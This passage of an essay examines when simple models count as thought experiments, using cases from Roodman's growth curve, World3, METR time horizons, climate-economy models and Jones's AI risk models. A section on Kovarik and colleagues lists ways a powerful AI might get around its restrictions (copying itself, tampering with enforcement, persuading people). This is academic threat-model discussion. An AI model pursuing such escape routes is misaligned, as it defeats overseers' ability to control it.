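GWP = $30.7 quadrillion / (2047 − t)^1.79

This is the doomsday equation with different numbers. It gives $1.5 billion for 10,000 BCE and about $79 trillion for 2019, both within about 10% of the recorded figures. Beyond the data, it gives $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and infinity in 2047.

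A smooth curve leaves no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions, so Roodman built a stochastic model, meaning one that includes chance. In outline, with Y for GWP:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + random shocks

If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a bigger economy tends to grow faster. On the smooth curve above, B is about 0.56, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.6 times as fast. The shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. In one simulated history the economy takes off before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not taken off by the year 5000.

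He hoped that chance would make the infinity possible without making it inevitable, but it remained almost inevitable. When he ran the model from 10,000 BCE, the probability that the economy would never explode was 1 in 100 million, and the median date of the explosion was 1527. When he started it from the real GWP of 2019, the probability of no explosion fell to 1 in 10^69 and the median date became 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

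A 1 in 10^69 probability of no explosion is believable only to someone who is certain of the equation. Roodman's simulations include random events and uncertainty about the parameters, but he says in a footnote that they leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. If a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the economy will stop following the equation before 2047 and never explode, her probability of no explosion is at least 1%, and the 1 in 10^69 adds practically nothing to it.

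Roodman also tested the model against history by fitting it only to data from before a given date, simulating many paths forward to that date and recording where the real GWP fell among them. He repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the real figures would be scattered evenly from the lowest simulated values to the highest, with no pattern from one date to the next.

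Gross world product in 1820 was higher than about 95% of the values in Roodman's simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new simulation started from the growth that had come before. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulated values. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

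Comparing actual growth with the smooth curve shows the same slowdown. The curve implies growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019, but gross world product had doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7% a year. Population showed this pattern in the 1980s, when the total still seemed to fit its curve but the growth rate had already fallen below the rate the curve implied.

### Why one assumption produces the infinity

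Roodman showed that his equation is a special case of standard models of economic growth, provided that the economy can invest in technology as it does in everything else. This is a better reason for the equation than its good fit.

His example is an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. In each generation, reinvestment increases every input by an amount equal to that generation's starting output. After one generation there are two units of each input. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation each input grows by 4, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. One more generation takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764.

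If technology stays fixed at one unit and nothing else changes, output goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. This is ordinary exponential growth, and it never reaches infinity. The economist Robert Solow, whose models became standard, assumed that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the economy. With this assumption, his models reproduced the steady growth of industrial countries over the previous century. But the assumption also implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast it invents things, which Roodman finds implausible.

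Roodman then added natural resources to the model, which the sun replenishes and production uses up. Growth took off as before, but the larger economy consumed resources faster than they could recover, and output collapsed. Roodman doesn't treat this as a forecast either, since people in the model can't respond by changing how they produce energy or use water.

He thinks the infinities should not be dismissed. They could mean that the model becomes inaccurate beyond a certain range, as Newton's physics does near the speed of light, because it omits something that starts to matter there. The missing factor might be the time people need to adopt inventions, or a shortage of energy. But he also takes the infinities as evidence that human development is unstable and could lead to a huge expansion or a collapse. If the long-run pattern continues, he considers AI the most plausible cause of another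 economic explosion, though output would not reach infinity.

This reading is a much weaker claim than the equation. But the instability is also a feature of the models, and it depends on the assumption that wealth keeps feeding back into innovation. Twelve thousand years of data support that assumption somewhat, but the past few decades, which have the best measurements, support it less.

### One curve or a series of growth modes

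The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a different structure in 2000, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He divided the history of world output into periods dominated by hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly steady exponential growth rate. Output grew about a hundred times faster in each new period than in the one before, and increased by a factor of a few hundred in each period before the next began.

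On Roodman's curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small ripples in a single long acceleration. For Hanson they are the main events, and almost nothing speeds up in between. Both versions fit the record tolerably well, because it is sparse and a series of ever steeper exponential curves looks much like a hyperbola from a distance. (In Roodman's data the first two figures are 5,000 years apart.)

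The hyperbola implies that growth should already be accelerating towards a date in the middle of this century, whereas on Hanson's account the economy could keep growing at the industrial rate for decades and then change abruptly. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that a new mode might appear within a century, with output doubling in days instead of years. But he was extrapolating from only two changes of mode, which is very little evidence about when a third will come or how fast growth will be afterwards. Economic models that include a risk of extinction also have to choose between these growth patterns.

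Many historians would object to both. They explain the Industrial Revolution by particular circumstances, such as Britain's coal prices, wages, trade and institutions. A curve for total world output includes none of these circumstances, and they might not have arisen. If the historians are right, a good fit to the past describes what happened but doesn't show that it had to happen. Roodman's tests partly support the objection, since his model could not account for the nineteenth century even when fitted to all the earlier data. Someone who favours a single curve can reply that many different local causes might still add up to a regular global trend, as many separate causes of death add up to predictable death rates in life insurance. But insurers can rely on those rates because they average over millions of customers, and there is only one world economy.

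People have been fitting curves to all of history for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the practice to the American historian Henry Adams, who proposed a general law of acceleration based on how fast coal output doubled. In 1909 he applied it to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a year before von Foerster's doomsday date.

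The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of this argument. He accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but he argues that a new technology always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. If he is right, one technology levelling off is no evidence against his forecast. But the forecast depends on there always being a successor, which past successors alone can't establish. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are largely of this sort. People who agree about the current technology can still disagree about how history works.

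### The Limits to Growth

One way to handle structural uncertainty is to publish several runs of a model without claiming which will come true. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) did this with World3, a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. World3 linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources, so that each could affect the others. For example, industry raised food production but also caused pollution that reduced it.

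In the "standard run", the team assumed that the relationships that had governed growth until then would stay much the same. Population and industry kept rising into the twenty-first century, then collapsed as resources became expensive to extract. When the team doubled the resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution then caused a collapse. The simulated world became stable only in runs where people deliberately limited population and industry.

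The team wrote that the graphs showed only how the system tended to behave, not exact predictions for any given year. Many readers took them as forecasts anyway. The team's description makes the graphs close to projections, so they still depend on whether the equations for resources, pollution and technology are roughly right.

Later researchers compared the runs with data. In 2008 Graham Turner, at Australia's national science agency, found that thirty years of observations matched the standard run well and the more optimistic runs poorly. In 2021 the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington compared newer data with the runs from a 2004 edition of the book and found the closest matches in the run with doubled resources and in one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops fairly soon in both, but it is followed by a steep collapse in the first and a much milder decline in the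 second.

After half a century of data, readers therefore still could not tell whether to expect a collapse. The runs start from the same conditions and contain the same forces driving growth. They differ mostly in limits that have little effect until the economy is large. Suppose two countries use a mineral at the same rate, which doubles every twenty years, and one has twice as much of it in the ground. The larger deposit lasts only about twenty years longer. Until the smaller deposit begins to run short, output in the two countries may look identical, and nobody can directly observe how much is in the ground.

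A match with the data is therefore weaker support for the standard run than it seems, because most of the data come from before the curves separate. The match shows that World3 reproduced growth during a period of growth, but the part people worry about comes after the curves separate.

### A short series with two growth rates

Modellers can also get very different results from the same curve by fitting it to different stretches of the data. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

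METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. The horizon had grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depended on where METR began its fit. Carrying 320 minutes forward for two years under each doubling time gives these results:

| Data used in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
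| From 2019 | 196 days | about 70 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | about 250 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | about 1,600 hours |

A person working full time would need less than two weeks for a 70-hour task and about nine months for a 1,600-hour one. All three projections use an exponential curve and include the same recent systems. If progress underwent a lasting speed-up around 2024, including the older data makes the estimate too low, but if the speed-up was temporary, leaving them out exaggerates the trend. To choose a starting year, the modeller has to judge whether something in the world changed, because the fit does not determine this.

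Measurement error matters much less here. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If we lower the starting point by the full 20% and keep the doubling times, the projections fall to about 56 hours and 1,260 hours, which still differ by a factor of 22.

Early evidence favours the faster rate. The horizon would grow from 320 minutes to 16 hours in under five months at a doubling time of 89 days, and in about ten months at 196 days. In March 2026, about four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Both the 70-hour and the 1,600-hour projections are well beyond that point, so METR would need much longer tasks to find out which is closer.

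## What it means to use a model as a thought experiment

*The Limits to Growth* warned readers not to take World3's graphs as exact predictions, and Roodman gave a similar warning about the infinities in his model. Clancy went further and called his whole exercise a set of quantitative thought experiments. Anyone can call a model a thought experiment, even after its forecasts have failed, so the term needs a strict definition.

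A modeller uses a model as a thought experiment if she claims only that her conclusion follows from her assumptions. If she also says that the assumptions are true, she needs evidence from outside the model.

A thought experiment is different from a bad prediction. Someone who seriously claimed in 1960 that the population would become infinite in 2026 made a false prediction. Calling it a thought experiment later would not change that, because the difference depends on what she asked people to believe at the time.

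A scenario can be just a set of assumptions, such as "a war halves the world's grain trade". It becomes a thought experiment when someone works out the consequences. Suppose a country imports 60% of its grain, loses half of those imports and holds stocks equal to two months of consumption. Its supply falls 30% short of consumption, so the stocks run out in a little under seven months unless people eat less or farmers grow more.

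The economist Deirdre McCloskey has argued that economic models are metaphors and should be judged as metaphors, for example by whether they are apt. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, objects that this leaves open the main question of how the world resembles the model and why anyone should think it does. Calling a new technology a genie out of its bottle suggests that nobody can take it back, but gives the reader no steps to check. In the grain example, by contrast, the reader can check every step and replace any number she disputes.

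Most of the models that philosophers discuss as thought experiments are toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, places them between realistic simulations, which can be too complicated to follow, and verbal thought experiments, which usually lack a working mechanism.

### Arguments and conflicts between concepts

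The philosopher John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in vivid dress. It starts from premises about an imaginary case and adds details that the conclusion does not need. His view fits Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones well:

1. Suppose that heavier stones fall faster.
2. Tie a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone.
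3. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster.
4. Both cannot be true, so the supposition is false.

The argument works without anyone picturing the stones. To conclude that all objects fall at the same speed, Galileo also needs the premise that only weight could affect speed. A feather falling through air shows that this premise is not always true. On Norton's account, the conclusion is only as reliable as the premises, and we know those, if at all, from ordinary experience.

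Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in 1964 that thought experiments can also expose a conflict in the concepts people use. One of his examples, also from Galileo, concerns the word "faster". Suppose one ball falls 5 metres while another slides down a frictionless ramp 10 metres long from the same height. The first lands after about 1 second and the second after about 2, so the falling ball seems faster. But the sliding ball covers the last 5 metres of its ramp in about 0.6 seconds, less time than the falling ball takes to cover the same distance. Both balls reach the bottom at the same speed.

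Someone who uses "faster" for all of these comparisons will contradict herself when they disagree, but she may never have noticed because they agree in most everyday cases. Kuhn thought that discovering the contradiction teaches her about the world as well as about her vocabulary, because in using the old concept she had assumed that the comparisons would always agree.

Norton can reply that Kuhn's example is also an argument, which derives a contradiction from the way people use a word. Norton's account is hard to reject for a model written in equations, because every premise and step is written down. The model cannot contain more information about the world than the modeller put in. But Kuhn explains why the exercise can still be worth doing. People often hold conflicting premises for years without noticing, for instance that a 1% yearly risk of extinction is negligible and that humanity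 will probably last a thousand years.

### Economic models as caricatures

Economists' models usually contain premises that everyone knows are false. Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian defended this in 1978 by comparing the models to caricatures. In a passage Sugden quotes, they say a modeller may deliberately distort the world to make part of it clearer.

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market is a good example. Suppose the values that owners in a town place on their cars are spread evenly between $0 and $20,000, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Each owner knows how good her car is, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale.

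At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $10,000. At $7,500, the better cars leave the market, and the average one left is worth only about $5,600 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, so no car is sold, even though every sale could have made both buyer and seller better off. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, the average car would be worth $10,000 to an owner and $15,000 to a buyer, and trade would go ahead.

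Real used-car markets don't vanish, so the result is an exaggeration. Gibbard and Varian said that the conclusions of such a model should hold up when the caricature is changed. Suppose the worst car is worth $10,000 instead of nothing, and buyers value cars only 20% more than owners do. The price then settles at $15,000, and only the worse half of the cars are sold. If buyers value them 50% more, as before, every car is sold.

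The total collapse therefore depended on particular numbers. More generally, sellers' private knowledge can shrink the market by keeping the better cars out, and it doesn't increase trade in any of these versions.

### Schelling's segregation model

In 1978 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how cities divide by race. He told readers to put dimes and pennies on an 8 × 8 grid and move them according to a simple rule. A grid of sixteen squares is enough to show the process. Here D and P are households from two groups, and dots are empty squares:

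```
Start          End

D P . D        D . P .
P D P P        D D P P
D . D P        . P D P
P P D .        P P D D
```

A household is content if at least a third of its neighbours, counting diagonals, belong to its own group. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where it would be content, measuring distance along rows and columns. Taking the discontented households in order from the top left, the moves are:

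1. The D in the top right corner has two neighbours, both P. The empty square beside it would give it only one D among four neighbours, so it moves to the bottom right corner.
2. The P at the left of the second row has one P among its four neighbours. It moves to the empty square in the third row.
3. The D at the left of the third row also has one neighbour in four from its own group. It moves up into the square that the P has just left.
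4. The P in the top row was content at the start, with two P households among its four neighbours. The last two moves have left it with one in four, so it moves one square to the right.

Everyone is now happy. All four quarters of the board were mixed at the start, but now three contain only one group and the fourth has three Ds and one P. The share of neighbouring pairs that belong to the same group has risen from 38% to 55%, although no household asked for more than a third. This happens because people who are happy where they are can become unhappy when others move, as the last move shows.

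The rule does not force segregation. Everyone is also content on a full board where the two groups alternate like the colours of a chessboard, since households in the corners have exactly a third of their neighbours from their own group and all the others have more. Sugden ran the model on a computer and found a very strong tendency towards segregation, but he says he cannot prove it must occur.

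### Credible worlds

Strictly speaking, Schelling's model shows only that certain moves on a grid produce certain patterns. Real people don't live on grids, and they differ in more than colour. Sugden asks how such a model can still teach us something about Chicago.

Sugden sees Schelling's grid as an imaginary city rather than a real one with the complications removed, because nothing one could remove from a city would leave a chessboard. Schelling invited readers to reason from this imaginary city to real ones, much as someone who has seen segregation in Baltimore and Philadelphia might expect to find it in Cleveland. The inference is inductive, so it can fail. Sugden thinks it deserves more confidence if the imaginary world is credible, meaning that it could have been real given what we know about how people behave. He compares such a world to a realistic novel, whose characters never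 lived but must act as real people like them would.

This account gives less support to models of unprecedented catastrophe than to Schelling's model. Mild preferences about neighbours exist, and so does segregation, so we can reasonably suspect that the preferences help cause the segregation. Someone modelling an unprecedented catastrophe can only argue from a supposed cause to an effect that nobody has seen. Sometimes the cause, such as a cheap way of making viruses, does not exist yet either.

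The formal model may also not be what persuades the reader. *On the hidden thought experiments of economic theory* argues that papers in theoretical economics often contain informal thought experiments before the formal model, and that these don't rely on the same idealised assumptions as the model. Schelling, for example, wrote about baseball players choosing tables in a cafeteria before he introduced his grid of coins. A reader convinced by the cafeteria example may mistakenly think the grid convinced them.

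### How something could happen

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, draw a more modest conclusion from Schelling's grid. They separate toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from those that stand alone. A model of one planet circling the sun belongs to the first type. It ignores the other planets, but an astronomer can use Newton's laws to add them and correct the orbit. Schelling's model stands alone, because we have no established theory of cities to predict what would happen if we added incomes, rents and mortgage lenders.

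For that reason, they argue, Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, but not whether it arose that way in Chicago. The model is still useful because many people had assumed that sharp segregation must come from strong racism or deliberate policy, and one counterexample is enough to show that it need not.

Models of unprecedented technological risk stand alone in the same sense. Critics sometimes dismiss accounts of how something could happen as "just-so stories", plausible tales without evidence. Veit (2019), in *Modeling Morality*, replies that explanations come in degrees and can improve as researchers fill the gaps, using the evolution of human morality as his example. Researchers in that field can at least compare a model with how humans behave today, while a modeller of extinction has much less evidence to fill the gaps with.

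Nguyen (2019), in *It's not a game*, is more optimistic about toy models. He argues that a simple model can represent the world accurately if people interpret it properly, and that it gives up precision for generality. On this view, Akerlof's model would be false as a measurement of the car trade but could still be accurate about which way hidden information pushes that trade.

### When a model earns the label

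These accounts disagree about how much a toy model can teach, but together they suggest four conditions for calling a model a thought experiment:

- The modeller states her conclusion as a conditional: if these assumptions hold, this follows.
- The result that she uses is a direction, a threshold or a possibility.
- That result survives when someone replaces her assumptions with others that are equally reasonable.
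- She says which inputs are measurements and which are her own judgements.

The first and last conditions follow from Norton's view that the conclusion can be no better than its premises, since a reader can't assess premises she can't see. The robustness condition comes from Gibbard and Varian. It also guards against a modeller who chooses her assumptions to get a result. Sugden (2023), in *Good and bad justifications of analytical modelling*, criticises economists who start with behaviour that seems to contradict standard theory and then look for extra assumptions, however unrealistic, that allow the theory to explain it. He thinks such exercises have little or no scientific value, because economists can nearly always find such assumptions.

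A model used as a thought experiment should not give a standalone probability of catastrophe as its result, because that probability usually changes with every number in the model, including the guesses. It can still give a probability as part of an if-then statement, such as the chance of surviving a century if the yearly risk stays at a given level, but it is a mistake to report that probability without the assumption.

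Schelling's model meets all four conditions. He offered it to show what could happen, he invited readers to change the rule and the shape of the board, and the one-third rule is clearly not a measurement.

### The dispute over climate-economy models

The conditions are harder to apply to models that governments use. Integrated assessment models link emissions to warming, warming to economic losses, and those losses to their present value. Economists use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

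In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that integrated assessment models of climate change are close to useless for choosing policy. He wrote that some of the inputs are arbitrary and have huge effects on the results, and that the equations for economic damage have no basis in theory or data. He also argued that the models can't be used to learn anything about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which matters most, and that they create an illusion of knowledge and precision.

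The discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one, illustrates his point about inputs. A loss of $1,000 a century from now counts as $226 today at a rate of 1.5% a year and as $20 at 4%. Economists have defended both rates, partly on ethical grounds that no measurement could settle. When a US government working group averaged the results of three models in 2010, it got about $5 a tonne at a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%.

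The damage equations have the same problem as von Foerster's curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one economist puts the percentage of income lost at 0.25 × T² and another at 0.04 × T⁴, where T is warming in degrees Celsius. Both equations give a loss of 1.6% at 2.5 degrees. At 6 degrees the first gives 9% and the second 52%, and we have no data from a world that warm to test them against.

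Defenders of the models reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that an explicit model makes the argument more rigorous than unaided judgement does. An official who rejects a carbon tax has also weighed future losses against present costs, but in her head, where nobody can inspect the discount rate. Two economists who report $5 and $35 can compare their models and find that they agree about the climate and disagree only about the discount rate.

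This is a good reply, but it defends a different use of the models from the one Pindyck attacked. Using a model to find the assumption two people disagree about meets all four conditions. The working group labeled its inputs by publishing its discount rates, but its central figure of $21, which agencies could put into their cost–benefit analyses, does not meet them all, because it is a point estimate that changes severalfold under other reasonable assumptions.

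This discipline also depends on people understanding the model. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, each based on demographic data. It is more realistic than Schelling's grid, but they doubt that anyone can grasp it. If people arguing about a policy can't tell which of a model's equations produced the answer, the model does little to discipline their argument.

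Pindyck proposed judging directly how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, as analysts had to do with nuclear war during the Cold War. Even this approach needs a small model. Suppose a policy costs 2% of income and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 40%. A simple comparison of expected losses favors the policy if the probability of the catastrophe is above 5%. If a lost dollar hurts more when people are poorer, the threshold is lower, at about 4% under one standard assumption, that each halving of income hurts equally. If the catastrophe would cost only 20% of income, the threshold roughly doubles.

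This shows what people need to form a view about, though not how likely the catastrophe is. The threshold is also much less sensitive than the social cost of carbon to assumptions about how much a lost dollar matters.

### The label as a shield

Critics can object that calling a model a "thought experiment" lets its author avoid defending it. She can publish a striking number, let it influence policy, and answer every criticism of the assumptions by saying she never claimed they were true.

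Sugden considers a similar defence of Schelling and Akerlof, that they were only exploring concepts. He thinks their cautious remarks would be disingenuous if they meant only this. Both men wrote at length about real markets and neighbourhoods and plainly wanted readers to take their models seriously as explanations. A modeller who recommends that a foundation spend money because of her results would also be disingenuous if she said she was only exploring concepts.

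People also repeat a model's numbers more often than the warnings attached to them, as the World3 team discovered. Newspapers were still printing von Foerster's doomsday date 66 years after he published it.

A defender can answer the first part of the objection by applying the conditions to how people use a result, not to what its author called it. Anyone who acts on "if A, then B" because they expect B has asserted A and has to defend it, whether they built the model or are quoting the modeller.

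The second part is harder to answer, because an author can't control what others repeat. She can make misreading less likely by publishing a threshold instead of a probability. "There is a 6% chance that this policy does more harm than good" is easy to quote as a forecast, even if she warns against doing so in the next sentence, whereas it is awkward to quote "This policy does more harm than good if it adds more than 0.1% a year to the risk of extinction" that way.

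### What a simple model leaves out

A simple model may also leave out what makes a technology dangerous. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, illustrate this with a rocket. Alice points a rocket at the Moon and says it will land there, but Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle their argument, however carefully Alice does the calculation. A model with a moving Moon is better, but it must also include the Moon's diameter, because a rocket that is slightly off course can still hit the edge.

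They apply the same test to a claim about AI: that almost any goal, if a powerful enough system pursues it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true. The argument for it is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, that humans depend on those surroundings, and that a powerful system could get around any restrictions. A model that is informative about this argument must meet several conditions:

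- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" cannot be basic elements of the model. If the system simply chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
- The system must be able to change or dismantle nearly anything in its environment.
- Some outcome in the model must represent human extinction.
- The system must have at least one way around its restrictions, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever enforces the restrictions, or exploiting something that its designers did not know.

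The modeller must also have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Each condition makes the model more complicated, and a model that meets them all might be too complicated to analyse rigorously. Testing the claim by experiment instead might require building increasingly powerful AI, which could be dangerous if the claim is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI poses an extinction risk.

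The objection weakens reassuring models more than alarming ones. One of their examples is a robot that its makers have told to stay inside a chalk circle. If a modeller gives the robot no action except moving around inside the circle, it will never get out, but only because she assumed that it couldn't rub out the chalk or persuade someone to release it. Her result is no evidence that real restrictions would hold. A model in which the robot does escape can show that a particular restriction is insufficient, if the escape relies on abilities a real system could have.

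Alarming models can leave out something important too. Akerlof's market collapses partly because the model contains no guarantees or brand names, which real sellers use to reassure buyers. A model of an AI system that overpowers its makers might omit monitoring, rival systems or the time it takes to build anything. It could still show that disaster is possible without those protections, but not that it is likely in the real world.

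Kovarik and colleagues' own partial answer is that researchers might be able to divide the question into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. One group could ask when a badly specified goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, and another could ask which restrictions a system can get around. This works only to the extent that the parts are independent, and these two may not be. A system that has gathered more computers and money has more ways around its restrictions, so a restriction that holds in the second group's model might fail against the system in the first group's model.

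## Economic models that trade growth against extinction risk

Economists who model extinction risk have mostly asked how much danger people should accept in return for higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) assumes that faster growth from AI brings more danger and works out when to stop pursuing it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) doubt that stopping is safe. Both models are simple enough for a reader to trace each result to the assumption that produces it.

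### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses only T, the number of years to run the AI. After that, growth and risk both end, and if humanity has survived, consumption stays at the level it has reached. Relative to today's consumption, that level is c = e^(0.1T), and the chance of surviving the T years is e^(−0.01T).

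One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% in every later year, but it also brings a 1% chance of losing all those years. The size of the population and the discount rate affect the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

0.01 × v < 0.10

which means as long as v is below 10. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. A typical value for the life of a 40-year-old is around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years she might have left, and average consumption is about $40,000. AI is therefore worth running at first. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, and the best time to stop is when it reaches 10.

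To find that time, Jones needs a utility function, u(c), which scores how good a year of life is at consumption c and gives death a score of zero. If u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, then

v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Suppose that each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. Utility is then logarithmic, and the function that matches today's value of 6 is u(c) = 6 + ln c. Here c × u′(c) is 1, so v is also 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, at which point consumption has risen by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or about 67%, so society does best by accepting a one in three chance of extinction. (US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.)

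Relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them when γ is 1 (the logarithmic case) and a quarter as much when γ is 2. With γ at 2, the utility function that matches today's value is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, which gives v = 7c − 1. Since v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57, society in this case runs AI for only four and a half years and survives with a probability of about 96%.

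| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1.1 | 22 | 9.3-fold | 20% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.3-fold | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Jones reports the results for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and the other two follow from his equations. Raising γ from 1 to 1.1 cuts the running time almost in half.

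The answer is also sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, AI is worth running only while v is below 5, and v is already 6, so society should never switch it on, whatever the curvature. At 0.5% a year with logarithmic utility, society should run AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of about 50%. Safer AI leads this society to accept a higher total risk because it runs the AI for much longer. Jones calls his values of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he cautioned Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive.

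### What anyone knows about the curvature

Economists estimate γ from choices people make at ordinary incomes, such as how much to save or work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe estimates of up to 2 as standard, a range that covers almost the whole table.

A 55-fold rise would take the average American's consumption to about $2.2 million a year. Some people already consume that much, but their choices are weak evidence about a society in which everyone is that rich, because these people are unusual and live among others whose labour they can buy.

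The cautious answer needs less extrapolation. If γ is 2, society stops when average consumption is 57% above today's. Many Americans already consume that much, so researchers could look for evidence at such incomes. For someone with twice the average consumption, v would be about 6.7 if utility is logarithmic and 13 if γ is 2. But if the evidence favoured the logarithmic curve at double today's consumption, the best stopping time would depend on the curve's shape up to 55 times today's consumption.

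With γ at 2, Jones's function implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead. Much of the world's population lives on less and plainly values being alive. With the logarithmic function, the threshold is about $100 a year. The curve with γ at 2 could therefore be roughly right for Americans and badly wrong for the poor, which is a reason not to trust any one curve at incomes far above today's.

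Jones also points out that poorer people would accept more risk for extra consumption because they have more to gain from it. He told Gilson that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. His model leaves out these differences by giving everyone the same consumption and the same γ.

### A single gamble, and longer lives

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk. If society adopts AI, the technology either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow at 10% a year forever. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculated the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

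| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better. Ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that improvement.

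Longer lives are worth more because they add years instead of improving years that people already have. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and each person has a 1% chance of dying in a given year, so the weight on later years shrinks by 2% a year. If AI halves the death rate, the weight shrinks by 1.5% a year instead, which makes the future about a third more valuable. That gain alone would offset a 25% chance of losing everything.

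Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% in one of Jones's examples with γ at 2. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same reduction raises it from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on a fixed birth rate, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

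These numbers also depend on treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that a planner who gave extinction extra weight would accept less risk. He leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones later estimated how much it would be worth spending to make AI safer, instead of modelling a choice between growth and survival (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, 2025). He again values a life at $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person. If the danger lies in the next two decades, he calculates that spending 5% of national income a year could be justified. In his full model, spending at least 1% a year is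 worthwhile in most of the cases he tried, even if future generations count for nothing.

The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Spending 5% a year makes sense if it removes the whole risk, but if it removed only a tenth, the same reasoning would support about 0.5%. According to DT Next, Jones wrote that the question had at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure.

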